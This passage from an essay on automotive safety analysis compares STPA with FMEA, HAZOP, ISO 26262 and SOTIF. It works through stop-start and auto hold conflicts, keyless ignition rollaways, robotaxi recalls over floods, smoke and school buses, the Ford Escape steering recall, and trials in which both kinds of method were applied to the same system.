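STPA's advocates often cite accidents in which nothing broke. Thomas teaches with the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which hit the surface of Mars at about 80 km/h. Its legs deployed during the descent, as planned, and the vibration caused the footpad sensors to send a momentary touchdown signal. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as specified. Thomas says that no component failed. An engineer from the older component-failure tradition could answer that the specification was wrong, because it let the computer act on a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air, and that a wrong specification is a fault like any other.

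Car engineers have the same dispute. It is hard to settle in general because a method that finds a conflict between a brake feature and an engine feature may miss a camera's inability to see through smoke.

### Features that work against each other

Auto hold keeps the brakes on after a car stops, so the driver can take a foot off the pedal. Engine stop-start switches the engine off at a standstill to save fuel. Adaptive cruise control follows the vehicle ahead, and some versions can stop and move off with it. *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) warns that independent controllers for these three features may interfere with each other. An earlier case study of three driver-assistance systems, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014), found conflicts that would have prevented the systems from operating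 successfully on the road.

A hypothetical example shows how such a conflict could become dangerous. A car is waiting on a 10 percent uphill slope with its engine off and auto hold on. The vehicle ahead moves away, so cruise control requests acceleration. Auto hold releases the brakes in response, but the engine takes another second to restart and drive the wheels. In that second the car rolls back about half a metre, towards anyone behind it.

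In STPA's terms, auto hold stopped applying the brakes too soon, even though all three features followed their specifications. The brake engineers could have tested auto hold thoroughly in a car without stop-start and never seen the problem, because the engine would already have been running.

Checking every combination of features quickly becomes impractical. If the three features had eight contexts each, analysts would have to consider 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, combinations. Placke's method instead starts from the unsafe control actions already found for each feature and guides analysts towards commands that could conflict. Placke and colleagues say that this finds the potentially unsafe scenarios without listing every combination, so it remains usable with many controllers.

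A common way to resolve a conflict is to give one feature priority, but this doesn't work on the hill, because the car never moves off if auto hold always has priority and rolls back if cruise control always does. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* similarly reports that, for simulated features, priority can be insufficient and that coordinating the features through a physical variable involved in the interaction worked better. On the hill, that variable might be wheel torque, and auto hold would release the brakes only once there was enough torque to hold the car.

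This remedy needs a signal from the engine to the brakes, and the two probably belong to different teams. *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA* (Suo, 2016) addresses this difficulty with software that turns the analysis of each feature into formal requirements, checks whether the conflicts between features have been resolved, and identifies which decisions the design teams must make jointly. Engineers using this approach therefore change the requirements before the car is produced.

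Owners' manuals describe rules of this kind in production cars. In one Mercedes-Benz manual, releasing the brake pedal restarts the engine if the brake-hold function isn't active, so stop-start depends on the state of brake hold. The 2019 Ram 1500 pickup restarts its engine when the brake vacuum runs low, for example after the driver has pressed the pedal several times. The vacuum assists braking, so maintaining it takes priority over saving fuel.

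Coordination is harder when the controllers are in different cars. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that cooperating vehicles depend on their interactions but may come from different companies. In that case, no single manufacturer sees the whole control structure.

### Confusion about who is in control

Stop-start can also mislead a driver who has stopped, hears no engine, and reasonably believes that the car is off. The owner's manual for a Saturn hybrid, *2008 vue hybrid*, warns that if the driver then starts to get out, the engine will restart as soon as the driver releases the brake pedal, and the car can move forward.

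A stop-start system can restart the engine while the driver is leaving the car, which is an unsafe control action. No part has failed, because the system is designed to restart the engine when the driver releases the brake. But the driver may release the brake either to drive off or to get out, and the brake pedal signal alone does not distinguish between the two.

The manufacturer evidently knew about this hazard before it sold the car, because the manual describes it. The manual advises drivers to shift to Park and switch off the ignition before getting out, which works only if they know and remember the advice. The Mercedes-Benz manual describes a warning tone that sounds if the driver leaves the car after stop-start has switched off the engine. Under certain conditions, the Ram shifts itself into Park, which is the better remedy because it doesn't depend on what the driver believes.

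A driverless car can have a related problem with people outside it. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives one reason as the vehicles' failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The unsafe control action was moving off while an officer was signalling the car to stop. A robotaxi could do this even if it had read the traffic light correctly, because an officer's signals override the light. An STPA analyst drawing the control structure would have to decide where to put the officer. If the diagram showed only the car, the road and the company's remote staff, it would have no arrow for the officer's command, and the later steps of the analysis would probably miss it.

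### A requirement nobody wrote

In 2007, NHTSA received its first complaint that a car with a keyless ignition could roll away. The complainant had test-driven a Lexus ES 350 and a Toyota Camry and was "shocked to discover" that the start/stop button defeated an older safeguard. With a traditional key, the complaint explained, the car had to be in Park before the driver could turn off the engine and remove the key. In the new cars, the driver could turn off the engine in Drive by touching the brake and pressing the button. Safety Research & Strategies' *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards* quotes the complaint.

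In a car with a start button instead of a key, the driver's command to switch off the engine is unsafe if the car is still in Drive and the driver is about to get out. This can happen while the button, engine and transmission all work correctly, because the design lacks a requirement that the car must not be left free to roll. The old ignition lock enforced this mechanically, so probably nobody had needed to write it down before electronics replaced the key.

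Manufacturers relied on sounds and visual alerts, which Safety Research & Strategies says drivers often didn't notice or understand. The firm also harshly criticizes a recommended practice that SAE published in January 2011. Congress eventually required NHTSA to act. An ordinary person had noticed the problem on a test drive, so finding it didn't require an elaborate analysis. Still, someone had to ask what happens when a driver switches off the engine in each gear, including those in which a sensible driver wouldn't do it.

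### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the water as "untraversable". The car slowed but didn't stop, and the flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

The unsafe control action is that the driving software didn't command a stop before the water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something unusual ahead, so the cause looks more like a rule that was reasonable for a large puddle but wrong for a flood than a blind or broken sensor. The recall form lists the component involved as the fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving system, which is the entire system that drives the car.

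Stopping for all standing water would also be a bad rule, because a car that halts on a 40 mph road for a few centimetres of rainwater may be hit from behind. A context table for the "stop" command would need water depth as a variable, and the analyst would have to ask how the car could determine it. In camera images, the surface can look much the same whether the water is five centimetres deep or fifty.

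Waymo first restricted its robotaxis' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews, and said it was "refining" its operations during intense rain. The restriction is a legitimate safety measure that keeps the car out of the situation in which the software makes the wrong choice, but it depends on predicting where the floods will be. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

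Waymo already had weather procedures to refine, so someone there had probably thought about floods. But the published chronology starts with the incident, and anyone who fills in a context table for it now has the benefit of hindsight.

### Smoke

Two months later, on 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into the scene of a fire in Las Vegas. The fullest account, IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), is a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Thick smoke hid the scene, and the emergency crew had not yet closed the road with cones. The car entered, tried to steer away, braked hard during the turn and stopped. Zoox's remote staff then told it to reverse, while the crew put out cones. No one was injured.

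The Zoox taxi's first unsafe control action was to continue into smoke that hid the road. Braking hard mid-turn may have been a second, although it is hard to say what the car should have done by then. Neither IT之家 nor Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, mentions a broken sensor. Zoox recalled the software of all 105 vehicles. It had no record of an earlier incident like it.

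According to Thomas, effective control requires, among other things, that the controller be able to ascertain the state of the system. A working camera can't meet this condition in dense smoke, but it can still supply an image in which the road has disappeared, and software could treat that as a reason to stop. The choice of a software remedy suggests that at least part of the weakness lay in how the car interpreted the camera's images.

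The missing cones may matter as much as the smoke. Cones, signs and flashing lights are feedback that other people provide, and a design can come to depend on them without anyone writing the assumption down. They are likely to be absent in the first minutes of an emergency.

### Is a wrong requirement a failure?

The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Thomas defines a failure as an event in which a component doesn't operate according to its specification. By this definition, a flawed specification is not a failure, so methods that look for failures will miss it. He considers this a serious gap because most software-related accidents can be traced to incomplete or flawed requirements.

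Defenders of ISO 26262 reply that the standard's concept of failure is wider. The 2011 edition defined a failure as the loss of an element's ability to perform a function "as required", and a note added that an incorrect specification is a source of failure. On this view, a bad requirement is a systematic fault, like a programming error shared by every car of the same design. The 2018 edition defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault, which leaves more room to argue about whose intention counts.

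The robotaxi recalls do look like systematic faults in one respect, because the defect is present throughout the recalled fleet, whereas a cracked solder joint would be expected in only some vehicles. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about Waymo software that could let vehicles hit roadway barriers, estimates that 100 percent of the 1,212 vehicles had the defect.

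The reply is strongest when the design can be measured against a higher requirement. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The unsafe control action was proceeding too early. The law on stopping for school buses is clear, so the car's behaviour departed from what Waymo must have intended, whatever the software specification contained.

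The fault in handling school buses may have been an ordinary programming error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until just before the 5 November release. If earlier versions handled school buses properly, an update introduced the fault, and ISO 26262's requirements for careful software development and testing are meant to prevent such errors.

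Later events make this explanation less convincing. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports. Waymo said it had fully deployed its correction by 17 November. Almost a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. This doesn't show that the correction was useless, since the period after it was about four times as long as the period before. But the incidents continued, so the problem was probably wider than one bad release. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has also been examining the incidents in Austin, Texas, to determine their probable cause.

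The keyless ignition is a harder case for the defenders. The engine stopped when the driver switched it off, and there was apparently no written requirement about the gear for the design to violate. One can still call the rollaway a malfunction by arguing that the designers must have intended the car to be safe to leave. But if "design intent" includes everything a reasonable person would have wanted, every accident becomes a malfunction, and the definition no longer helps an engineer decide where to look.

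The first reply is therefore right about classification, and a company can't excuse a dangerous requirement by pointing out that its software met it. But calling the requirement a fault doesn't give an analyst who works through a parts list a way to find it beforehand.

### What a HAZOP could have found

The second reply is that engineers don't rely on a parts list alone. They find many of the hazards that component-failure analysis supposedly misses earlier, when they do a HAZOP for the HARA. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) overstates the case when it says that the hazards in a HARA relate to individual component failures. The Volpe team identified its five lane-centering hazards without knowing what the components were, and its HAZOP even covered the danger of the system disengaging as designed.

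Applied to the cases above, the guidewords have mixed success:

| Case | Most useful guideword | What the analyst would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes release before the engine restarts | Loss of function, applied to holding the car | The rollback, but not the clash between features that causes it |
| Engine restarts as the driver gets out | Not requested | The hazard, if the analyst notices that a released pedal isn't always a request |
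| Robotaxi moves off against a police signal | Loss of function, applied to obeying an officer | The hazard, if obeying officers is a listed function |
| Driver switches off the engine in Drive | None | Nothing, unless keeping a parked car still is a listed function |
| Robotaxi slows but enters a flood | Less than intended, applied to braking | The hazard |
| Robotaxi drives into smoke | Loss of function, applied to detecting the road | The hazard |

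These judgements were made with hindsight, and another analyst might fill in some rows differently. But the defenders have a good point about the flood and the smoke, because "the car brakes less than it should" is a routine HAZOP entry that an analyst can write without knowing what happened in San Antonio.

A HAZOP can identify a hazard such as "brakes too little", but engineers can still miss the reason it will happen. Under ISO 26262, they write a safety goal and look for malfunctions that could violate it, such as a failed brake actuator or a corrupted speed signal. That search doesn't cover deep water in front of a car with no faults. The Volpe team, for instance, deliberately excluded cases where sensors misread the road because of poor light.

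The HAZOP fails earlier with the start/stop button, because switching off the engine when asked is the correct performance of the function and leaves no deviation to examine. An STPA analyst asks when the command would be unsafe, and the gear is an obvious candidate for the context because the driver controls it too. This gives STPA an advantage, but it would also miss the problem if nobody included the gear, just as the lane-centering context tables left out the badly chosen path.

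### What SOTIF covers

The third reply is that ISO 26262 was never meant to address these hazards alone, and that SOTIF covers the rest. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, centres on the *triggering condition*, which is something in a driving scenario that exposes a weakness in the design and so leads to dangerous behaviour. The weakness may be in the specification, such as a rule that lets a car continue into water of unknown depth, or in performance, such as a camera's limited range in smoke.

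The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They analyze the known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and change the design, or restrict where the car may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. Each one they find moves to area 2, where they can work to reduce its risk.

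The smoke in Las Vegas fits this scheme well. Dense smoke without cones was probably in area 3 until the incident on 20 June 2026 moved it to area 2, and the software update was meant to move it to area 1. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads are also a standard SOTIF measure. For robotaxis, the defenders are right that the industry has a standard that covers these hazards.

It covers less of the rest. ISO 21448 is written for functions that need proper awareness of their surroundings to be safe and that obtain it from complex sensors and processing. Lane centering and robotaxis clearly belong there. A start/stop button doesn't, and neither, on a natural reading, does a conflict between auto hold and engine stop-start. A company could apply the standard's ideas to them anyway, but one that stayed within the stated scope of both standards could leave these hazards to neither. (The Lexus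 and the Camry are older than both standards, so they don't show that a compliant company would have made the same mistake.)

SOTIF also doesn't fully specify how to solve the problem it assigns. Area 3 consists, by definition, of scenarios that nobody has thought of. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) notes that there are so many critical scenarios that guaranteeing safety by testing would take billions of miles, and proposes using STPA to characterise the four areas. ISO 21448 also lists STPA among its suggested methods of analysis. Because a company may use STPA to do its SOTIF work, "SOTIF covers the rest" is a weak argument against STPA.

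Waymo's recalls over closed roads show what happens when many hazards are discovered in traffic. The barrier recall came in May 2025. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). Robotaxis had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The second of the two recalls that Rivers describes, in November 2026, concerned closed freeway lanes. Days before, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that one car had tried to get past a police cruiser that was deliberately slowing traffic.

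An STPA analyst would probably cover all of these cases with one constraint, that the car must not enter any part of the road that is closed to it. The analyst would then ask how a road can be closed, and the answers would include gates, signs, cones, police officers and a fire crew that hasn't had time to put out signs or cones. This is a more promising way to find new cases than waiting for them to occur. But the car would still have to recognise a closed road, and a list of the ways people close roads doesn't enable the software to tell a closed lane from an open one with a few stray cones beside it.

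## Hazards from failing parts that STPA can miss

Broken parts are still a common reason for car recalls. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, the Volpe centre's companion to its lane-centering study, Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018) reviewed 41 recalls. The largest group involved failed mechanical parts, such as tie rods and the steering column, and the next largest involved failed actuators, such as the assist motor. To replace the older methods, STPA has to find these failures as well as flawed requirements.

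### The claim that STPA covers everything

Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons carried out so far, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, and many more. They also argue from theory that a method based on STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, "can include" all the older results, because STAMP allows for chains of failures along with other causes.

The theoretical argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model can allow for a worn connector without prompting analysts to list it.

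Whether comparisons show that STPA finds everything FMEA finds depends on how closely two findings have to match. Sotomayor Martínez (2015), in *System theoretic process analysis of electric power steering for automotive applications*, compared the two methods in an MIT thesis that Thomas and Leveson supervised. Some of the causes found with STPA corresponded directly to causes in the FMEA, but others matched them only at a higher level of abstraction. If "the sensor reports the wrong torque" counts as finding "a pin in the sensor's connector has corroded", then STPA probably does find everything FMEA finds, but an engineer who has to choose a connector might not accept that match. In at least one comparison, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), FMEA found some hazards that STPA did not.

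People who repeat the claim don't always meet it in their own analyses. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores et al., 2019) describes the causes found with STPA as a superset of those found with other techniques. But its analysis of automatic emergency braking assumes that there are no manufacturing defects and that all the components work correctly, although it does list component failure as a possible reason for missing or incorrect information. An ordinary FMEA of the same brakes would include manufacturing defects.

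### Where a failing part can escape

A control structure leaves out most of the parts. In the lane-centering diagram, the arrow labeled "position in the lane" stands for cameras, chips, cables and connectors. Analysts add the sensors in step 4, but no rule requires them to continue down to a solder joint. Sharma and colleagues decided that more detail in their control loop would add no value. They also drew up twelve scenarios, but dropped the detailed ones because the causal factors started repeating after three. That is understandable, since "component failure" reads the same whichever component it refers to. The answers would have differed if they had worked from a circuit diagram. A reviewer can compare a design FMEA with the parts list and see that a certain resistor has no row, but STPA has no equivalent check.

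STPA also gives no failure rates. An analyst can use it to record that a relay might stick, but not to estimate how often, so STPA cannot show that the hardware meets the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D.

STPA can miss a latent fault for a different reason. Suppose a car has two lane cameras and one fails without anybody noticing. The control module keeps using the other camera, and all its steering commands are still correct, so an analyst who works backwards from unsafe commands has none to start from. The danger comes when the second camera fails, perhaps a year later.

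An analyst using STPA could write a scenario in which both cameras fail, but STPA has no procedure for going through combinations of independent faults. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs. FMEA has no such procedure either, but the minimal cut sets of a fault tree list the combinations that cause its top event.

STPA does better if the backup has its own command. For example, Das and Taylor's power steering system has a relay to cut off excess current. The analyst will ask why the relay might stay closed when the module commands it to open, and a stuck relay is an obvious answer. The first fault is already part of the context, so the scenario includes both faults. But it doesn't include how long the relay may have been stuck, which engineers need to know to decide how often the car should test it.

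Shared causes of failure are hard to see for a similar reason. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If two cameras share a power supply, the diagram shows two separate feedback arrows but may omit the supply because it sends no commands.

The Volpe team's guidewords cover power supplies, and its power-steering study lists 24 causal factors under that heading. However, the analysts applied the guidewords to one component at a time. Loss of 12-volt power to the control module and loss of power to a sensor are separate entries, and neither shows whether the same broken wire could cause both. Engineers need a dependent failure analysis, or at least a wiring diagram, to find out.

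Leveson and Thomas's handbook uses a 2013 aircraft incident as an example of why STPA's systems approach is needed. A battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke. The aircraft had valves to direct the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valve controls. The incident is a textbook dependent failure with a shared cause, and an analyst using either approach would have had to ask what powered those controls.

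### A worn sensor in the Ford Escape

In May 2014 Ford reported a power steering defect in certain model year 2008 to 2011 Escape and Mercury Mariner vehicles. Recall 14V-284 is a good test of the two approaches because it involved both a part that wore out and a decision about how the software should respond. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2018) describes the case in detail.

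A torque sensor in the steering column measured how hard the driver was turning the wheel, and a control module used this signal to set the force of an electric assist motor. The sensor relied on contact between conductive surfaces, which degraded at or near the straight-ahead position, where drivers hold the wheel most of the time. This made the signal noisy. The steering wheel might shake a little at first. When the module eventually registered a sensor fault, it immediately cut the power assistance, without a warning light or sound. The assistance stayed off until the driver restarted the car.

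The driver could still steer, because the steering wheel remained mechanically connected to the road wheels, but steering became much heavier at low speed. NHTSA cites a Transport Canada experiment in which drivers unexpectedly lost steering assistance during a right turn at about 10 km/h. In every vehicle tested, at least 40 percent of drivers failed to complete the turn without stopping or leaving their lane. None made an unsafe turn when they knew they had no assistance, so the surprise was more dangerous than the extra effort.

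Early in production of the 2011 models, Ford began using a sensor with lubricant on the conductive surfaces. The recall changed the software so that, after a single torque-sensor fault, the module keeps assisting for the rest of the drive and alerts the driver with a lamp and a chime. If the fault persists, the module may withhold assistance, but not until the driver next starts the car. Dealers replaced the sensor only if the module had already stored a fault code for it.

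The Volpe analyses of a generic power-steering system suggest what each method would have recorded. The FMEA lists 19 causes for a torque sensor that reads too low, including ageing, contamination or corrosion, and connector failures. The STPA includes an internal hardware failure that makes the torque sensor report the wrong value as a causal factor, and the guidewords for sensors include degradation over time. Neither method does much better than the other at this level of detail. Both cover wear, but neither mentions a conductive surface, because the team had no particular sensor to examine.

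The difference would appear once engineers had Ford's actual design. With the benefit of hindsight, the entries might look like this:

| | Design FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Conductive surface in the torque sensor | Control module stops assisting during a low-speed turn |
| Explanation | The surface wears near the straight-ahead position, so the signal becomes noisy | The module treats the noisy signal as a failed sensor and removes assistance |
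| Consequence | Loss of power assistance | The driver, who has had no warning, can't complete the turn |
| Likely remedy | Lubricate the surface or choose another kind of sensor | Keep assisting for the rest of the drive and warn the driver |

FMEA would lead an engineer to the part and the lubricant, but STPA would lead more directly to the change Ford made in the recall.

An FMEA team might even have counted the dangerous response as a safety measure. Steering systems check for faults partly because a bad signal could make the motor turn the wheels by itself, and removing assistance prevents that. Becker and colleagues list a complete shutdown of assistance as a possible safe state. They note that it resembles one of their hazards, the unintended loss of assistance, but in the safe state the system removes assistance in a controlled way, perhaps gradually, and informs the driver. Ford's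 original software did neither. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (2022) is about an extended version of FMEA that covers such responses.

However, STPA alone would not have shown that the new software was safe. Continuing to assist with a faulty torque sensor is acceptable only if the sensor can't make the motor steer hard. Ford told NHTSA that the motor's input during the shaking was limited to about 2 newton-metres, which a driver can easily manage. If the sensor had tended to stick at a reading of full effort to the left, the same software could have steered the car out of its lane. The engineers had to know how the sensor failed before they could choose the right response.

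The recall repair seems to have worked. By the end of 2017, NHTSA had received 22 complaints that alleged crashes, and 15 of them involved cars that had not yet had the repair. Those 15 included all ten complaints that alleged injuries. Of the seven cars that had had the recall repair, only one showed evidence of collision repairs, after a minor bump in a parking lot.

The sensors kept failing, though, and remained the main cause of steering malfunctions in the repaired cars. Ford did not pay to replace them after the software update. The owner who petitioned NHTSA had lost her power steering 65 days after her update and had to pay for a new steering column, although her fault code pointed to the motor. NHTSA sympathized but denied the petition because Ford had removed the safety risk. An STPA analyst who had included customer dissatisfaction among the losses would have had a reason to fix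 the sensor too.

### How far the replies go

STPA's defenders can reply that analysts are free to enter failures in step 4, as the handbook itself does. In one of its scenarios, an aircraft's automatic brakes don't come on because their controller doesn't know that the aircraft has landed. The handbook lists possible reasons, including a wet runway, a delayed signal and a failed wheel-speed sensor, and ends the list with "Etc." This is a good answer to the claim that STPA ignores broken parts, but an analyst could still miss one that the list doesn't name.

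They can also reply that analysts can refine the model as far as they like, even down to the surfaces inside a torque sensor, which in principle removes the problem of abstraction. But an analyst who lists how each part can fail, and with what effect, is doing an FMEA. It may be simpler to divide the work between methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) used a relative of HAZOP to find technical and procedural deviations in a medical robot, and STPA to analyze unsafe control actions arising from its interaction with users.

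Refinement helps only partly with latent faults. If the diagram shows both lane cameras, an analyst is more likely to notice that the control module needs to know whether each one is working, but still has no systematic way to go through the combinations. Refinement helps even less with shared causes, because a more detailed control structure still shows only commands and information. It doesn't show, for example, that two cables run through the same hot corner of the engine bay.

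Defenders of STPA reply that failure rates would be fictitious. Leveson and Thomas discuss an aviation requirement that an aircraft lose all wheel braking on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. They accept that this may have been reasonable when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure probabilities, but argue that nobody can ensure it for a system full of software. They are right about software, but the numerical targets in ISO 26262 apply only to hardware, and a company still needs failure rates for its transistors and relays.

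Estimated hardware failure rates can also be badly wrong. The maker of the aircraft batteries had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If wear in the Ford sensor caused just 1 percent of cars to lose steering assistance during 9,500 hours of driving, the failure rate would be about 1,050 FIT. That is about ten times the 100 FIT limit recommended for ASIL B, the rating Becker and colleagues gave to unintended loss of steering assistance. Engineers who assumed a constant failure rate might not have predicted this wear.

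Even a rough failure rate can help people decide what to do. NHTSA found that after 6 to 11 years on the road, fewer than 10 percent of the Escapes and Mariners had needed a sensor or steering column replacement that could be related to a torque-sensor fault. It considered this low because estimated ten-year failure rates ranged from 16 to 68 percent in earlier investigations that influenced power-steering recalls. An STPA of each system could have described how drivers would lose steering assistance, but it could not have shown which systems would fail most often.

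## Trials of both kinds of method on the same system

Supporters of STPA and users of the older methods can test their disagreement by applying both kinds of method to the same system and comparing the results. However, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that earlier comparisons came largely from people who had helped to develop STPA. In one, a team that included Leveson and Thomas studied a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses. The finding may well be right, but people who know one method much better than another will probably get better results with it.

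### Two analysts and an emergency brake

Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system. Radar, a camera and other sensors monitor the road ahead, and a collision controller estimates the probability of a crash. If there is a risk, the controller warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, a brake controller applies the brakes and a torque controller cuts the engine's power. The researchers took their description of the system from patents and published papers, so neither analysis used a manufacturer's design documents.

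The STPA half of the comparison came from a 2014 paper by Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*. It reported that analysts with at most five years' experience, working part time, took about a week to find the unsafe commands and two more weeks to find their causes. (The 2014 paper names two analysts, but the 2017 paper names only one.) For the FMEA, Armin Beer, a consultant with 20 years' experience in industry, worked from the same description without seeing the STPA results. The team thought the two analyses took about the same time, but didn't measure this precisely.

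Beer's FMEA found 21 hazards. The STPA analysts examined 14 commands and signals and found 22. The lead author then matched the two lists, and Beer reviewed the matches and added one.

The paper gives two versions of the result:

| | In the diagram | In the table of matches |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by STPA | 9 | 11 |
| Found by both | 13 | 11 STPA hazards, matched to 13 FMEA hazards |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 | 8 |

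The versions differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. For example, the STPA list has one entry for a wrong or missing calculation of the car's status and the collision probability, while the FMEA has separate entries for a wrong collision probability and a wrong speed for the object ahead. So 13 FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries. Whoever drew the diagram seems to have got 9 by subtracting 13 from the STPA total of 22 instead of subtracting 11.

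The table is the better guide, and the team itself used 11 when it sorted the hazards by type. It reports that 18 percent of the hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components. That is 2 out of 11, and no whole number out of 9 gives 18 percent. The other percentages can be turned back into numbers in the same way (a hazard can have more than one type):

| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11 hazards) | Only FMEA (8 hazards) |
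|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA found more component failures than STPA and slightly more system hazards. Among the hazards that only one method found, FMEA has the higher percentage of each type, but the two methods found equal numbers.

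### What each analyst missed

These are the hazards that appear on only one list:

| Only in the STPA | Only in the FMEA |
|---|---|
| Braking without need (three hazards, with different sources) | Failure to switch from automatic to manual braking |
| Wrong data from object detection | Failure to switch from manual to automatic braking |
| Missing collision warning | Brake controller fails to activate the brakes |
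| Missing or wrong collision assessment (two) | Faulty radar and camera |
| Missing or wrong brake command (two) | Wrong signals from the car's other sensors |
| No command to limit air and fuel, or to switch off the engine (two) | Engine ignition fault |
| | Slow communication in the operating system |
| | Attacker posing as a measuring device |

The two entries about switching between automatic and manual braking are the most surprising, because STPA is supposed to be good at finding poor handovers between a driver and a computer. Beer gave both entries the maximum severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 80 out of 125, the joint highest in his table. He attributed both problems to software that mishandles events or queues.

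The STPA analysts considered the driver's braking only as a signal that resets the system, and they rated the loss of that signal as negligible. Their analysis had three controllers, all electronic. If they had also drawn the driver as a controller of the brakes, as the Volpe team did for the steering, they would probably have asked what happens when the driver and the computer brake at the same time.

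Equally surprisingly, Beer's FMEA table has no entry for a car that brakes when there is nothing in front of it, although a car that does this on a motorway may be hit from behind. FMEA can find this failure, since the 2017 paper's own example of a failure mode, in its explanation of the method, is a false activation of the brakes.

In both cases the analyst could have found the missing hazard with the method he was using, so the trial is weak evidence about the limits of either method.

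Some of the other differences may come from how the team matched hazards. "Wrong data from object detection" and "faulty radar and camera" look like the same problem, but the team counted the first as unique to STPA and the second as unique to FMEA. The same goes for a missing brake command and a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes. If both pairs counted as matches, STPA would have nine unique hazards and FMEA six. But the team was generous in matching a missing signal to apply the brakes with "frequent restarts of the system".

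In 2014, Sulaman and colleagues suggested that STPA might help analysts with limited experience to find a complete set of catastrophic hazards. The trial counts against this suggestion, because five of the eight hazards that the FMEA added had the highest severity rating.

### What counted as a hazard

Neither list contains hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense, although the 2017 paper quotes Leveson's definition. A system state such as "the car does not brake when it needs to" would qualify, but "Incorrect brake pressure determination due to missing vehicle status signal" describes how such a state could arise. Most of the 22 entries would probably be causes of two hazards, braking too little and braking without need.

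This affects the totals, because the STPA list has separate entries for wrong brake pressure caused by missing information about the car and by missing information about the object ahead. According to the 2014 paper, these are the same hazard with different causes, but they count as two of the 22.

Several of the 14 "commands" are actually sensor readings, such as the signals for object detection and accelerator position, which a standard STPA would treat as feedback. Asking what happens if each signal is missing, wrong or late is close to doing an FMEA of the signals. This may be why the team found that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". An STPA built around the driver's and the computer's commands might have looked less like the FMEA.

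The team saw a clearer difference in the causes the two methods identified. For a missing reduction in engine torque, the STPA lists an incomplete process model in the brake controller, a wrong collision assessment, a lost signal and a late signal. The matching FMEA entry gives a software defect in recognising the system's state as the cause. But FMEA also ranked the risks, which STPA doesn't do.

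### Twenty-one students and three methods

A trial with one person per method can't separate the method from the person. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, handled this better. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system:

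| System | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control (simplest) | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (most complex) | Group A | Group C | Group B |

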